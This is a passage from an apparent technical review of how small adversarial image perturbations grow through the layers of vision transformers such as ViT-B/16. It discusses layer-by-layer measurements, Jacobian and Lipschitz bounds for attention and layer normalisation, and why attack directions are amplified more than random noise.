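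$$\text{share} = \frac{|T_{\text{adv}} \setminus T_{\text{clean}}|}{|T_{\text{adv}}|}$$

At $p = 2\%$, the share is 30–40% in the middle layers and reaches 60–70% in the late layers, before dropping again in the last ones. For a module with 768 outputs, the attacked image's list holds about 15 neurons, so about five or six are new in the middle layers and nine or ten in the late ones.

If both lists held 15 neurons drawn at random from 768, they would have only 0.3 neurons in common on average, so the upper reference point for the share that differs is about 98%. Even where the attacked image's list differs most from the clean one, the two have far more neurons in common than chance would produce. This need not mean that much of the original image survives, because some neurons may be important for almost every image. Comparing the clean image with its target would help to separate the two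 explanations. Measuring the same share after adding slight noise to the clean image would provide a lower reference point.

The share drops in the last layers, even though the clean and attacked class tokens differ most there. The importance formula may explain the drop. Layer 11's updates to the patch tokens cannot affect the label, so the gradient of the class scores with respect to them is zero. If the sum covers only the patch tokens and the chosen output depends only on the class token, every neuron in layer 11 has an importance of zero and the ranking is arbitrary. If the sum includes the class token, the ranking depends on that token alone. Either way, the share in layer 11 does not measure the same thing as the share in layer 8. This argument applies only to layer 11, so a drop that begins earlier would need another explanation.

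### How large were the changes to the images?

The profile is only surprising if the attacked images really are close to the originals, and the reported settings leave this uncertain. Besides the cosine threshold of 0.97, the stopping rule includes an $\ell_2$ distance of 36, with no statement of the pixel scale. If this is a distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows an average change, in the root-mean-square sense, of

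$$\frac{36}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.093$$

per value. That is about 24/255, three times the common budget of 8/255, and a change of this size need not be imperceptible.

The threshold may not refer to pixels. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024), a related paper by part of the same group, used the same kind of attack on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The attack changed each image until it reached "a predetermined L2 distance and cosine similarity for the two representations". Read literally, this limits how far the attacked image's representation can be from the target's, but not how much the picture can change.

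Their figures support this reading. They measured the change to the pictures as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 1 is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10}(\text{root-mean-square change})$$

| Target of the attack on CLIP | $\ell_2$ threshold | Cosine threshold | Average PSNR | Approximate change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another image | 16 | 0.95 | 42.86 dB | 1.8/255 |
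| A text | 269 | 0.75 | 40.45 dB | 2.4/255 |

The $\ell_2$ threshold for text targets is 17 times the one for image targets, but images attacked with text targets changed only 1.3 times as much. The gap would probably be much larger if the threshold had limited the pixel changes. The average structural similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.975 for image targets and 0.962 for text targets.

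If the attack on ViT-B/16 behaved the same way, its perturbations were about two grey levels in size and hard to see. This is plausible but unproven, because the CLIP experiments used a larger network (ViT-L/14) and pictures from a robot's cameras. The measured pixel distances of the 500 pairs would confirm it or rule it out.

The size of the pixel change determines how much amplification there is to explain. If an image's pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, a change of 0.093 per value is a relative change of 19%. The network then has to amplify it only about fivefold to move the final class token by its own length. A change of 1.8/255 per value is a relative change of 1.4%, so the network would have to amplify it about 70-fold to get the same result.

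### What noise of the same size would do

Islam and colleagues report no profile for random noise, so their results show that differences grow in ViT-B/16 but not whether adversarial differences grow more than others. The harmless changes tested in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) also became easier to detect in a ViT's class token between a middle layer and the final output, so growth with depth is not enough to identify an attack.

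In at least one model, ImageBind, the final representation appears far more sensitive to optimised perturbations than to random noise. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* estimated how fast that representation changes along different directions in pixel space. The rate was about 100 times higher along attack directions than along random ones, and about 10,000 times higher than along directions chosen to leave the representation unchanged to a first approximation.

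These rates compare only the input with the final output, so they don't show where the hundredfold gap arises. The patch embedding could cause most of it, with all later layers affecting both kinds of change equally, or the gap could widen steadily with depth. Only measuring the effect of equal-sized noise at each layer would distinguish these two cases.

### A second look inside attacked vision transformers

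In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) had already studied how attacks meant to change the predicted label affect the layers of vision transformers. They used 10,000 ImageNet pictures and the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks to look for traces that could reveal an attack. Their main results are for ViT-S/16, a smaller relative of ViT-B/16 with the same number of layers, and for T2T-ViT, which builds its tokens in several steps.

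They used CKA to measure how similarly each pair of layers in the network arranges a set of images, which gives a matrix with one entry per pair. They then calculated how far the matrix for attacked images differs from a reference matrix for clean ones. They did not compare each attacked image directly with its clean version.

All the attacks changed the MLP outputs in ViT-S/16. The change was most noticeable around the seventh block (layer 6, counting from 0) and spread to neighbouring layers as the attacks became stronger. The attention head outputs were very stable, and only the strongest FGSM attack visibly affected them, and only in the first layer. The results for T2T-ViT were similar, with the effect centred on the fifth block of its main part.

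This doesn't necessarily contradict Islam and colleagues, who found the largest differences in the last three layers, because the two measures can peak at different depths even in the same network. The CKA matrix changes when an attack disturbs the usual relations between layers. Suppose an attack instead gave every image the representations of some other ordinary image at all layers. The clean and attacked runs would be completely different, but the matrix would hardly change, because the relations between layers would still be those of ordinary images. A disturbance around layer 6 is therefore compatible with a difference between clean and attacked images that keeps growing until layer 11, though it doesn't confirm such growth.

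The effects inside the network were also small. Lemarchant and colleagues calculated the matrix for batches of four images and used the Bhattacharyya coefficient to compare the results for clean and attacked batches. The coefficient is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The last column gives this coefficient for the layers that reacted most.

| Attack on ViT-S/16 | Largest change per value, in grey levels | Accuracy | Overlap of clean and attacked batches |
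|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.4% | |
| PGD | 0.3 | 51.4% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.8 | 20.5% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 1.3 | 11.4% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 2.6 | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| FGSM | 7.9 | 8.9% | 0.97 |
| FGSM | 15.8 | 10.6% | 0.93 |

The traces inside the network depended on the size of the perturbation rather than on how much it lowered accuracy. PGD with a budget of 2.6 grey levels lowered accuracy more than any other attack in the table but left almost no trace in this measure. The strongest FGSM attack left the clearest trace, although the model classified slightly more images correctly under it than under that PGD attack. The PGD attacks were cruder than usual. Their step size of 0.025 was larger than the whole range within which a pixel value could move, so each step pushed the values to the edge of the budget and could not refine them. A more careful PGD attack might have lowered accuracy further.

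CKA doesn't distinguish layers well when it is computed on batches of only four images. Four vectors with hundreds of entries each tend to be roughly equally far apart in any layer, so different layers can look alike whatever the images show. Lemarchant and colleagues also calculated the departure from the reference matrix for clean batches, which shows how much of it occurs without an attack. This controls for ordinary variation between batches, but not for the effect of adding random noise to the same images.

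The largest FGSM attack, at 16 grey levels, strongly affected the first layer of ViT-S/16. The pixel scale of the ViT-B/16 study is uncertain, but if its perturbations had averaged 24 grey levels, one might expect clear effects in its first layers too. Islam and colleagues found mostly small early differences, which fits perturbations of a few grey levels better. This is only weak support, because the models, attacks and measures all differ.

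### Are the early layers really unaffected?

Several other findings suggest that the early layers respond to a perturbation even when their token vectors stay close to the clean ones. Lemarchant and colleagues also measured the distance in the image between patches that attend to each other. PGD attacks shifted this distance in several attention heads of ViT-S/16, mostly in the first blocks. Most heads hardly changed, so an average over all heads would hide the effect.

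Gao and colleagues measured how strong blur and noise changed the entropy of the attention weights in ViT-B/16. Entropy is high when a token attends evenly to many others and low when it concentrates on a few. Attention was more concentrated for the corrupted image than for the original in the early layers, and more spread out in deeper layers. A single distance per layer cannot show whether attention became more concentrated or more spread out. However, the study used visible corruptions, not optimised perturbations.

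Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that the early layers make convolutional networks vulnerable to attack. When they retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet models, retraining only the later layers was not enough to make the models robust. The outputs of the early layers already differed statistically between attacked and ordinary images.

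This does not contradict a high cosine similarity in early layers. Suppose an attack shifts every image's representation by 2% of its length, always in the same direction and at right angles to the clean vector. The cosine similarity is still 0.9998. But if ordinary images vary by much less than 2% along that direction, the attacked images are easy to tell from clean ones, and later layers could respond strongly to the shift. Cosine similarity measures the change relative to the length of the whole vector, which can be very large compared with the variation that carries the relevant information.

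### How general is the profile?

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* reports successful feature matching on DeiT, BEiT, Swin and two other families of vision transformers, so a small change to an image can greatly change the final representation in many of these models. But the experiments covered only the output, so they do not show whether the difference between clean and attacked images grows gradually, jumps at one layer or peaks in the middle.

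Yun and colleagues compared clean and attacked images layer by layer, but in four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13), each on three datasets. On average, the largest squared growth ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios. This suggests that perturbations grow in a few large jumps, although squaring exaggerates how concentrated the growth is. The researchers also tested the resulting detector on a ViT-B/16. A detector that works there does not show that perturbations grow the same way in that model, because it doesn't use the clean version of an image and relies partly on how stable the output is. They say their validation does not cover models trained in other ways, such as DINO and MAE, which learn without labels.

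The profile may also depend on the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language models. Its design assumes that pixel noise mainly disturbs early features, while attacks on an image's meaning or on a visible patch of it show most clearly deeper in the network. This assumption is not a measured profile, but it fits the contrast between the strong FGSM attack, which affected the first layer of ViT-S/16, and feature matching, which moved the last layers of ViT-B/16 the most. Testing it would require running both attacks on one model at the same perturbation size.

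Even if the same layer-by-layer profile held for every attack, it would not show at which layer a disturbance does the most harm. *Later Is Better* (2026) examined distortions introduced at single layers of DeiT-S and found that the network amplified the early ones most.

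## What allows a small change to grow inside a transformer?

For a small enough change, each layer acts on the difference between the clean and the perturbed run like a matrix. Let $\delta_\ell = \tilde z_\ell - z_\ell$ be the difference before layer $\ell$, with all tokens stacked into one long vector. The matrix is the layer's Jacobian $J_\ell$. To first order, $\delta_{\ell+1} \approx J_\ell\,\delta_\ell$, and applying this layer after layer gives

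$$\delta_{12} \approx J_{11} J_{10} \cdots J_1 J_0 \, E \, \delta_x$$

where $\delta_x$ is the change to the pixels and $E$ is the linear map of the patch embedding.

The growth factors of successive layers therefore multiply, so a small difference can become large without any single layer being unusually sensitive. If each layer lengthens the difference by a factor of 1.2, twelve layers lengthen it by $1.2^{12} \approx 8.9$. If the attacked images differed from the originals by about two grey levels, ViT-B/16 would have to amplify the difference 70-fold, or by a factor of 1.42 per layer if all layers contribute equally.

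How much a Jacobian lengthens a difference depends on the difference's direction. The largest factor is the spectral norm $\|J_\ell\|$, which equals the matrix's largest singular value. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on the total growth, but this limit can be far above the actual growth. For example, a network might have two numbers per layer, with even layers doubling the first and halving the second, and odd layers doing the reverse. Every layer has a norm of 2, so the limit for twelve layers is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, but each pair of layers cancels out, so no difference is larger after twelve layers than it was at the start. The total growth reaches the limit only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

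Real attacks can be too large for the first-order approximation to be accurate. On CaffeNet, perturbations optimised against a linear approximation of the network fell far short of their target. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the layer's average Jacobian along the straight line from the clean tokens to the perturbed ones makes the multiplication exact. But this average depends on the attack, so the clean image alone no longer determines the growth.

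### Growth through the residual connection

Because a layer adds to the residual stream twice, its Jacobian is a product of two factors:

$$J_\ell = (I + J_\ell^{\text{mlp}})(I + J_\ell^{\text{att}})$$

The identity matrix $I$ carries the incoming difference forward unchanged. The module Jacobians, which include the layer normalisation in front of each module, add a response to it. ViT-B/16 has 24 such factors. A growth of 1.2 per layer requires each module to add a response only 9.5% as long as the difference it receives, provided that the response points in the same direction. Other directions give very different results:

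| Direction of every module's response | Total growth after 24 modules |
|---|---|
| Same as the incoming difference | 8.9 |
| At right angles to it | 1.1 |
| Opposite to it | 0.09 |

Modules that each respond weakly to a small change can together make it grow a lot, grow hardly at all, or shrink sharply, depending on how their responses combine. An optimised attack can search for a change that makes the responses reinforce each other. The residual connection doesn't amplify the change by itself, but it carries the change forward unless some module cancels it.

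### The layers as steps of a differential equation

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* (Wang and Ruan, 2022) starts from the same residual structure. A network that computes $x_k = x_{k-1} + F_k(x_{k-1})$ resembles Euler's method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation $dx/dt = F(x, t)$ in small steps. Depth corresponds to time, and an attack corresponds to a small change in the starting point.

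Let $\Delta(t)$ be the difference between the two solutions, with an initial length of at most $\epsilon$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = F(\tilde x, t) - F(x, t) = J(t)\,\Delta + r$$

where $J(t)$ is the Jacobian of the update $F$, without the identity, and the remainder $r$ is of the order of $\|\Delta\|^2$. The length of $\Delta$ cannot grow faster than the length of $d\Delta/dt$, so

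$$\frac{1}{\|\Delta\|}\frac{d\|\Delta\|}{dt} \le \|J(t)\| + O(\|\Delta\|)$$

The left side is the derivative of $\log\|\Delta\|$. Integrating from the start $t_0$ to the end $T$ gives

$$\|\Delta(T)\| \le \epsilon \, \exp\!\left(\int_{t_0}^{T} \|J(t)\|\,dt + (T - t_0)M\epsilon\right)$$

where the constant $M$ covers the second-order terms. If $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore them, the final difference is at most the initial one times the exponential of the summed Jacobian norms.

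The derivation makes three assumptions. First, the update must have a finite Lipschitz constant, or largest stretching factor. Second, the perturbation must be small, and Wang and Ruan point out that enlarging an image can break this condition. They resized their images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, which makes the $\ell_2$ length of the same pattern seven times greater. Third, the network must follow the differential equation closely. This requires many small steps, and they concede that it is hard to know how many layers are enough.

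Multiplying the inequality $\|I + J\| \le 1 + \|J\| \le e^{\|J\|}$ over the layers gives the same exponential bound, to first order, without the differential equation. The product of the factors $1 + \|J\|$ is a tighter bound than the exponential. For twelve layers with $\|J\| = 0.2$, the product is 8.9 and the exponential is 11.0. With $\|J\| = 1$, they are 4,096 and about 163,000.

For trained networks, the exponential bound can be too large to be useful. Wang and Ruan measured an average norm of about 7 in one of their small eight-layer vision transformers, which puts the bound above $10^{24}$. By comparison, the final layer normalisation of ViT-B/16 gives every class token a length of about 27.7 before the learned scale and shift, so two class tokens can be at most about 55 apart at that point.

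### Why an upper bound neither proves growth nor ranks models

The exponent is a sum of norms, which are never negative, so the bound is never smaller than the initial difference. Suppose each layer's update subtracts half of the incoming vector. A difference then halves at each layer and shrinks to 1/4,096 of its original size after twelve layers. But each update's Jacobian has a norm of 0.5, so the exponent is 6 and the bound allows 403-fold growth.

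A network can be more sensitive than another even though its bound is much smaller. In the network that alternately doubles and halves its two numbers, the updates have a norm of 1, so the exponential bound is about 163,000, although nothing grows. A network that multiplies everything by 1.1 at each layer has a bound of only 3.3, but differences grow 3.1-fold.

Wang and Ruan nevertheless state a theorem that one network is more robust than another if its Jacobian norm is no larger at every depth. Their proof shows that the difference in the first network stays below the bound for the second, but the actual difference in the second may also be far below that bound, and so could be the smaller one. They write of their own measurements that a smaller average norm does not guarantee more robustness. Whether the label changes also depends on the direction of the final difference and on how far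 ahead the correct class was, neither of which appears in the bound.

### What layer normalisation does to the size of a change

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a token's $d = 768$ entries and $\hat x$ the token after layer normalisation. Leaving out the learned scale, the Jacobian of the normalisation is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{1}{d}\hat x \hat x^\top\right)$$

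where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. The two subtracted matrices remove any part of the change that shifts all entries equally or merely rescales the centred token. The factor $1/\sigma$ multiplies whatever is left. A token whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.5 has its change doubled, and one with a standard deviation of 4 has it cut to a quarter. The module behind the normalisation therefore responds to the size of a change relative to the token's own spread.

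Normalization does not rescale the residual stream itself. If a module and its learned scale would lengthen a suitable change by a factor of $1 + c$ when the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$ is 1, the factor at other values of $\sigma$ is $1 + c/\sigma$. With $c = 0.4$, the change grows by a factor of 1.4 at $\sigma = 1$ but only 1.1 at $\sigma = 4$. If the stream lengthens with depth, late modules must respond more strongly than early ones to produce the same growth.

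A single very large coordinate has a similar damping effect. In a token like those in XLNet's final layer, one entry of about 180 raises the standard deviation from 0.77 to about 6.5, so changes to the other entries are about eight times smaller after normalisation than they would be without the large entry. An attack that halved the large entry would nearly double all the other normalised values.

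Normalisation can also cause exponential growth. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved this for batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across a batch of images instead of each token on its own, in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. They considered networks without nonlinear functions, in which every weight matrix preserves length exactly. For any depth $m$, they found weights for which the largest stretching factor is at least $Ce^{\gamma m}$, where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants.

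The proof compares two almost identical inputs, one whose columns are linearly dependent and one whose columns are very nearly so. Repeated normalisation gradually pulls the nearly dependent columns apart, while the dependent ones stay dependent, so the two outputs end up far from each other. This lower bound proves that growth happens, but only for specially chosen weights and inputs.

The construction by Soleymani and colleagues, which omits mean subtraction for simplicity, does not carry over directly to a ViT. If layer normalisation, also without mean subtraction, replaces batch normalisation in their network, every token has a fixed length after the first layer. The weights preserve this length, so later normalisations don't rescale the tokens and differences stop growing. Real vision transformers also have attention, and their weights don't preserve length, so the argument rules out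 only this mechanism of growth.

### How a change passes through attention

A single attention head gives token $i$ the output $V\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$. Here $x_j$ are the normalised tokens, $V$ is the value matrix, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights come from applying a softmax to the scores $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$, where $A$ combines the query and key matrices. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give the first-order response to changes $\delta_j$ in the tokens:

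$$\underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\delta_j}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j - \bar x_i)\,(x_i^\top A^\top \delta_j)}_{\text{keys}} + \underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j - \bar x_i)\,(x_j^\top A\,\delta_i)}_{\text{query}}$$

where $\bar x_i = \sum_k P_{ik}x_k$ is the weighted average that token $i$ already receives.

The value term is the change in a head's output when the attention weights stay fixed, so that the head only averages the changes in the tokens. If all 197 tokens spread their attention evenly and the changes are unrelated and equally long, the average is about 1/14 as long as each individual change. But if every token attends only to the same patch and the value matrix preserves length, a change in that patch reaches all 197 outputs, and the total length of the difference grows by a factor of $\sqrt{197} \approx 14$.

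The other two terms describe shifts in the weights. In the key term, a change in another token alters how well that token matches token $i$'s query. In the query term, a change in token $i$ alters how well its query matches every token. Both terms contain the factor $x_j - \bar x_i$, so moving weight between tokens has an effect only if the tokens differ.

Suppose a token in ViT-B/16 divides its attention between two others. Each attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which have 64 entries each, divided by 8. If the two keys differ by a vector of length 20 and the query also has length 20, changing the query by 4% of its length along that vector shifts the difference between the scores by 2. This turns an even split of the attention into 88% to 12%, but a split that was already 99% to 1% only becomes 99.9% to 0.1%. A change of the same length in a random direction typically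 shifts the difference between the scores by about 0.25, which turns an even split into 56% to 44%.

### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A global Lipschitz constant would limit how much attention can stretch a change, whatever the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, showed that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant. The problem arises when a token is zero. All its attention scores are then zero, so its attention weights are equal, however large the other tokens are.

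One-dimensional tokens are enough to show this. Let the three tokens be $0$, $r$ and $-r$, and let $A = V = 1$. The output for the zero token is 0. If that token moves slightly away from zero, its output moves by the following factor:

$$\frac{1 + 2r^2}{3}$$

The factor is 1 for $r = 1$, 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$, so no finite bound holds for all $r$. The growth comes from the query term. A tiny change in the query is multiplied by the size of the other tokens in the scores, and then by the distance between their values. The softmax usually counteracts this, because large scores concentrate the attention on one token and leave little to shift, but it cannot do so when the query is zero, because all the scores are then equal.

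Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a score based on the distance between the query and the key. In the example, the zero token would be far from the tokens at $r$ and $-r$, so its attention weights on them would fall much faster than $r^2$ grows. They proved that this version has a Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices are the same, but need not have one otherwise.

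Standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. Wang and Ruan argue that vision transformers meet this condition because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which bounds the tokens and therefore every quantity in the attention Jacobian. This is consistent with the negative result, which allows tokens of any size, but it doesn't determine how large the constant is.

Castin and colleagues instead use layer normalisation, which limits the length of each input vector to attention to a radius $R$ that depends only on the learned scale and shift. This bound holds at every layer, however long the residual stream vectors have become.

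### The number of tokens

For $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}$$

For fixed $R$, this bound grows like $\sqrt n$. The most intuitive reason is that a single token can influence up to $n$ outputs through the value term. The bound roughly doubles from ViT-B/32, which has 50 tokens, to ViT-B/16, which has 197.

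They also proved a lower bound for heads whose value matrix is the identity. Unless $n$ is extremely large, some arrangement of the tokens has a stretching factor of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, which is 7 for 197 tokens. For the same number of tokens, the upper bound is about 4,900 if $\|A\|R^2$ is 100. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues measured a closely related quantity, which is never larger than $\|A\|R^2$, and found it to be of the order of 100 to 1,000. Both bounds grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, so the worst case does too, but the gap between them leaves its size uncertain. Many inputs are far from the worst case. For example, if all tokens are identical, the factor is 1 for any $n$.

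They passed real text of up to 100 tokens through attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 and computed the exact local constant for each passage. It grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, more slowly than the worst case. At that rate, going from 50 to 197 tokens would raise it by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. In pretrained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer passages also had larger tokens after normalisation. When they constructed token arrangements to be as sensitive as possible, the constant grew like $\sqrt n$.

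These rates come from text. A standard ViT has the same number of tokens at every layer, so the dependence on $n$ cannot explain why a change would grow more in layer 10 than in layer 2. It may help explain differences between models with different patch sizes.

### The distribution of the attention weights

Attention weights can differ from layer to layer, and Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include them in their bound:

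$$\|J^{\text{head}}\| \le \|V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|\mathcal M(P_i)\|\right)$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all tokens, $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $P_i$ is the row for token $i$. The Jacobian of the softmax is $\mathcal M(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, so its norm measures how much small changes in the scores can shift the weights. The term with $\|P\|$ accounts for the averaging of values, and the rest accounts for changes in the weights caused by changes in the query and keys.

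If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights in a row, the norm of $\mathcal M$ is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$:

| Attention of one token | Limit on the norm of the softmax Jacobian |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 197 tokens | 0.005 |
| 99% on one token, 1% on another | 0.02 |
| 90% on one token, 10% on another | 0.18 |
| Half on each of two tokens | 0.5 |

Attention shifts most easily when it is split about evenly between two tokens. It is stable when it is almost entirely on one token or spread evenly over many.

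When attention scores change, the softmax output changes by at most 0.5 times as much, whatever the distribution. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that earlier work had given the softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1, twice the correct value. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, also tested the limit on attention scores from ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge, and found that the highest factor across all heads, layers, tokens and images was below 0.5.

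On ViT-L, a vision transformer larger than ViT-B, the limit by Yudin and colleagues exceeded the true norm of the softmax Jacobian by only 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for a formula by Nair that uses only the largest weight. The bound for the whole head is less precise because it multiplies several worst cases. Its factor $\|X\|^2$ can grow in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, which is faster than the $\sqrt n$ growth found by Castin and colleagues. A single token with evenly split attention is also enough to set the maximum over $i$.

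In the example with $\|A\|R^2 = 100$ and 197 tokens, the part of the bound that covers shifting attention weights depends strongly on the directions of the tokens and how they spread their attention. If the tokens all point the same way and one of them splits its attention evenly between two others, this part is 19,700, four times the entire bound by Castin and colleagues. If the tokens are at right angles to one another and all have 99% of their attention on one token, it is 4. Real images appear to be closer to the second case. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones across the heads and layers of ViT-L.

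Concentrated attention can still be harmful. When all tokens attend mostly to the same token, a small perturbation hardly shifts the attention weights, but $\|P\|$ rises towards $\sqrt n$, and any change in that token spreads to all the others.

### From single modules to the whole network

Luo and colleagues explain two rules for extending bounds from modules to a whole network. When one function follows another, their Lipschitz constants multiply, and when a network adds two functions, their constants add. If attention has the constant $a$ and the MLP has the constant $m$, each including its normalisation, a transformer layer has a constant of at most $(1+a)(1+m)$.

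*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) gives a bound of this type for the ViT-B/16 encoder, with one factor per layer:

$$1 + \sqrt h\,\max_i\|W_i^V\|\,\|W^O\| + \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|$$

Here $h$ is the number of heads, $W_i^V$ and $W^O$ are the value and output matrices of attention, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices of the MLP. The formula is easy to compute because it needs only the weights. If both added terms were 1 in every layer, the formula would allow a change to grow by a factor of $3^{12} \approx 531{,}000$.

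This estimate may still be too low for a standard layer. It has no query or key matrices, so it leaves out changes in the attention weights, which are why attention has no global Lipschitz constant. It also omits the product $am$, which describes a change that passes through attention and then through the MLP of the same layer. If $a$ and $m$ are both 1, including the product would raise each layer's factor from 3 to 4 and the total to about 17 million.

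Bounds like these multiply the worst cases of separate layers, but the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Computing the norm of the whole network's Jacobian avoids this problem. For the twelve layers of ViT-B/16, the Jacobian has about 23 billion entries, but the power method finds its largest singular value without storing the matrix. The method starts with a random change and repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobian and its transpose, until the change points in the direction that the network stretches most.

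Yudin and colleagues did this, leaving out the patch embedding, for a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. They computed the norm at every test image and found that a training penalty based on their bound made the model less sensitive. The norm of the whole Jacobian is a better estimate of possible growth than any product of layer bounds, but it applies only to very small changes and does not show at which depth the growth occurs.

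Measurements at single layers suggest that layers amplify a change by different factors. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined vision transformers with differential attention, a variant that subtracts one set of attention weights from another. The study added random noise of up to 8/255 and estimated the local Lipschitz constant of each attention layer. The average estimate per layer was higher in deeper models, but within a model, later layers were often less sensitive than earlier ones. The estimates may be well below the true local constants, because random noise is unlikely to point in the directions that a layer amplifies most.

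## Do adversarial changes grow more than harmless changes of the same size?

Adversarial changes clearly grow more than harmless changes of the same size by the time they reach the output. In ImageBind's vision encoder, the final representation changed about 100 times faster along attack directions than along random ones. It is less certain where inside a network this difference appears. The most detailed layer-by-layer comparison of attacks with harmless changes covers only convolutional networks, and it does not keep the two kinds of change the same size.

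### Why direction matters

Consider a layer that acts on a small change like the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 3 and 0.3. A change of length 1 along the first axis comes out with length 3, one along the second axis with length 0.3, and one halfway between them with length 2.1. For a square matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, the typical (root-mean-square) growth of a random change and the largest possible growth are

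$$g_{\text{random}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2}{n}} \qquad\qquad g_{\max} = \sigma_1$$

In two dimensions a random change does fairly well, with a typical growth of 2.1 against a maximum of 3. In many dimensions it does badly, because it spreads over all of them. Suppose a layer acts on a vector with 768 entries, stretches a single direction by 3 and shrinks the other 767 to 0.3. A random change now typically shrinks to 0.32 of its length, while a change along the one strong direction still triples. If several such layers share the same strong direction, the lengths develop as follows:

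| Starting change of length 1 | After layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the strong direction | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 2.9 |

The random change shrinks at first, but by layer 4 it is growing threefold per layer, like the adversarial change, because the small part of it that lay along the strong direction now makes up most of the change. The adversarial change is still 28 times longer at that point. Comparing growth ratios only in the late layers of this network would therefore show no difference between an attack and noise.

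In a real network, different layers may stretch different directions most. An attacker who optimises the final result looks for the input direction that the product of all the layer Jacobians stretches most, and each layer may stretch the resulting perturbation only moderately.

### Do attacks find these directions?

A Jacobian stretches its first right singular vector more than any other direction. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that the perturbations of iterative attacks align strongly with the leading right singular vectors. Each attack step sends the image forward through the network and the gradient back, much as the power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose. A one-step attack does this only once. According to the paper, this is why training a network against one-step attacks does not protect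 it well against iterative ones.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed singular vectors of the Jacobians of hidden layers and added them directly to images. Using only 64 images, they built single patterns that changed the prediction for more than 60% of 50,000 images. The directions that a network stretches are evidently similar enough across images for one pattern to work on many of them, whereas a random pattern of the same size would not have this advantage.

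For vision transformers, the closest evidence comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025). Its attack combines right singular vectors of the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the pixels to make the model rank the top classes in a chosen order. The attack outperformed the previous best method on ViT-B, DeiT-B and two convolutional networks.

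Random noise does little to the class scores because most of it lies in directions that barely affect them. A classifier with 1,000 classes has a pixel-to-score Jacobian with 1,000 rows, so to first order, only the part of a change that lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions can affect any score. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so a random change has only about $\sqrt{1{,}000/150{,}528} \approx 8\%$ of its length in that space. A plain gradient step lies entirely within it, though the sign operation in FGSM and PGD pushes part of the step back out. This calculation covers only the overall map from pixels to scores, so we can't tell from it at which layer the rest of the change drops out.

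### Paired measurements in convolutional networks

Yun and colleagues looked at the stages in between. They paired each clean image with an attacked version and with harmless variants, and calculated the growth ratio $A_k$ between consecutive stages, which compares mean squared differences. For every transition they then set a reference bound from random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, pooled together:

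$$b_k = \text{mean}(A_k) + 3 \times \text{standard deviation}(A_k)$$

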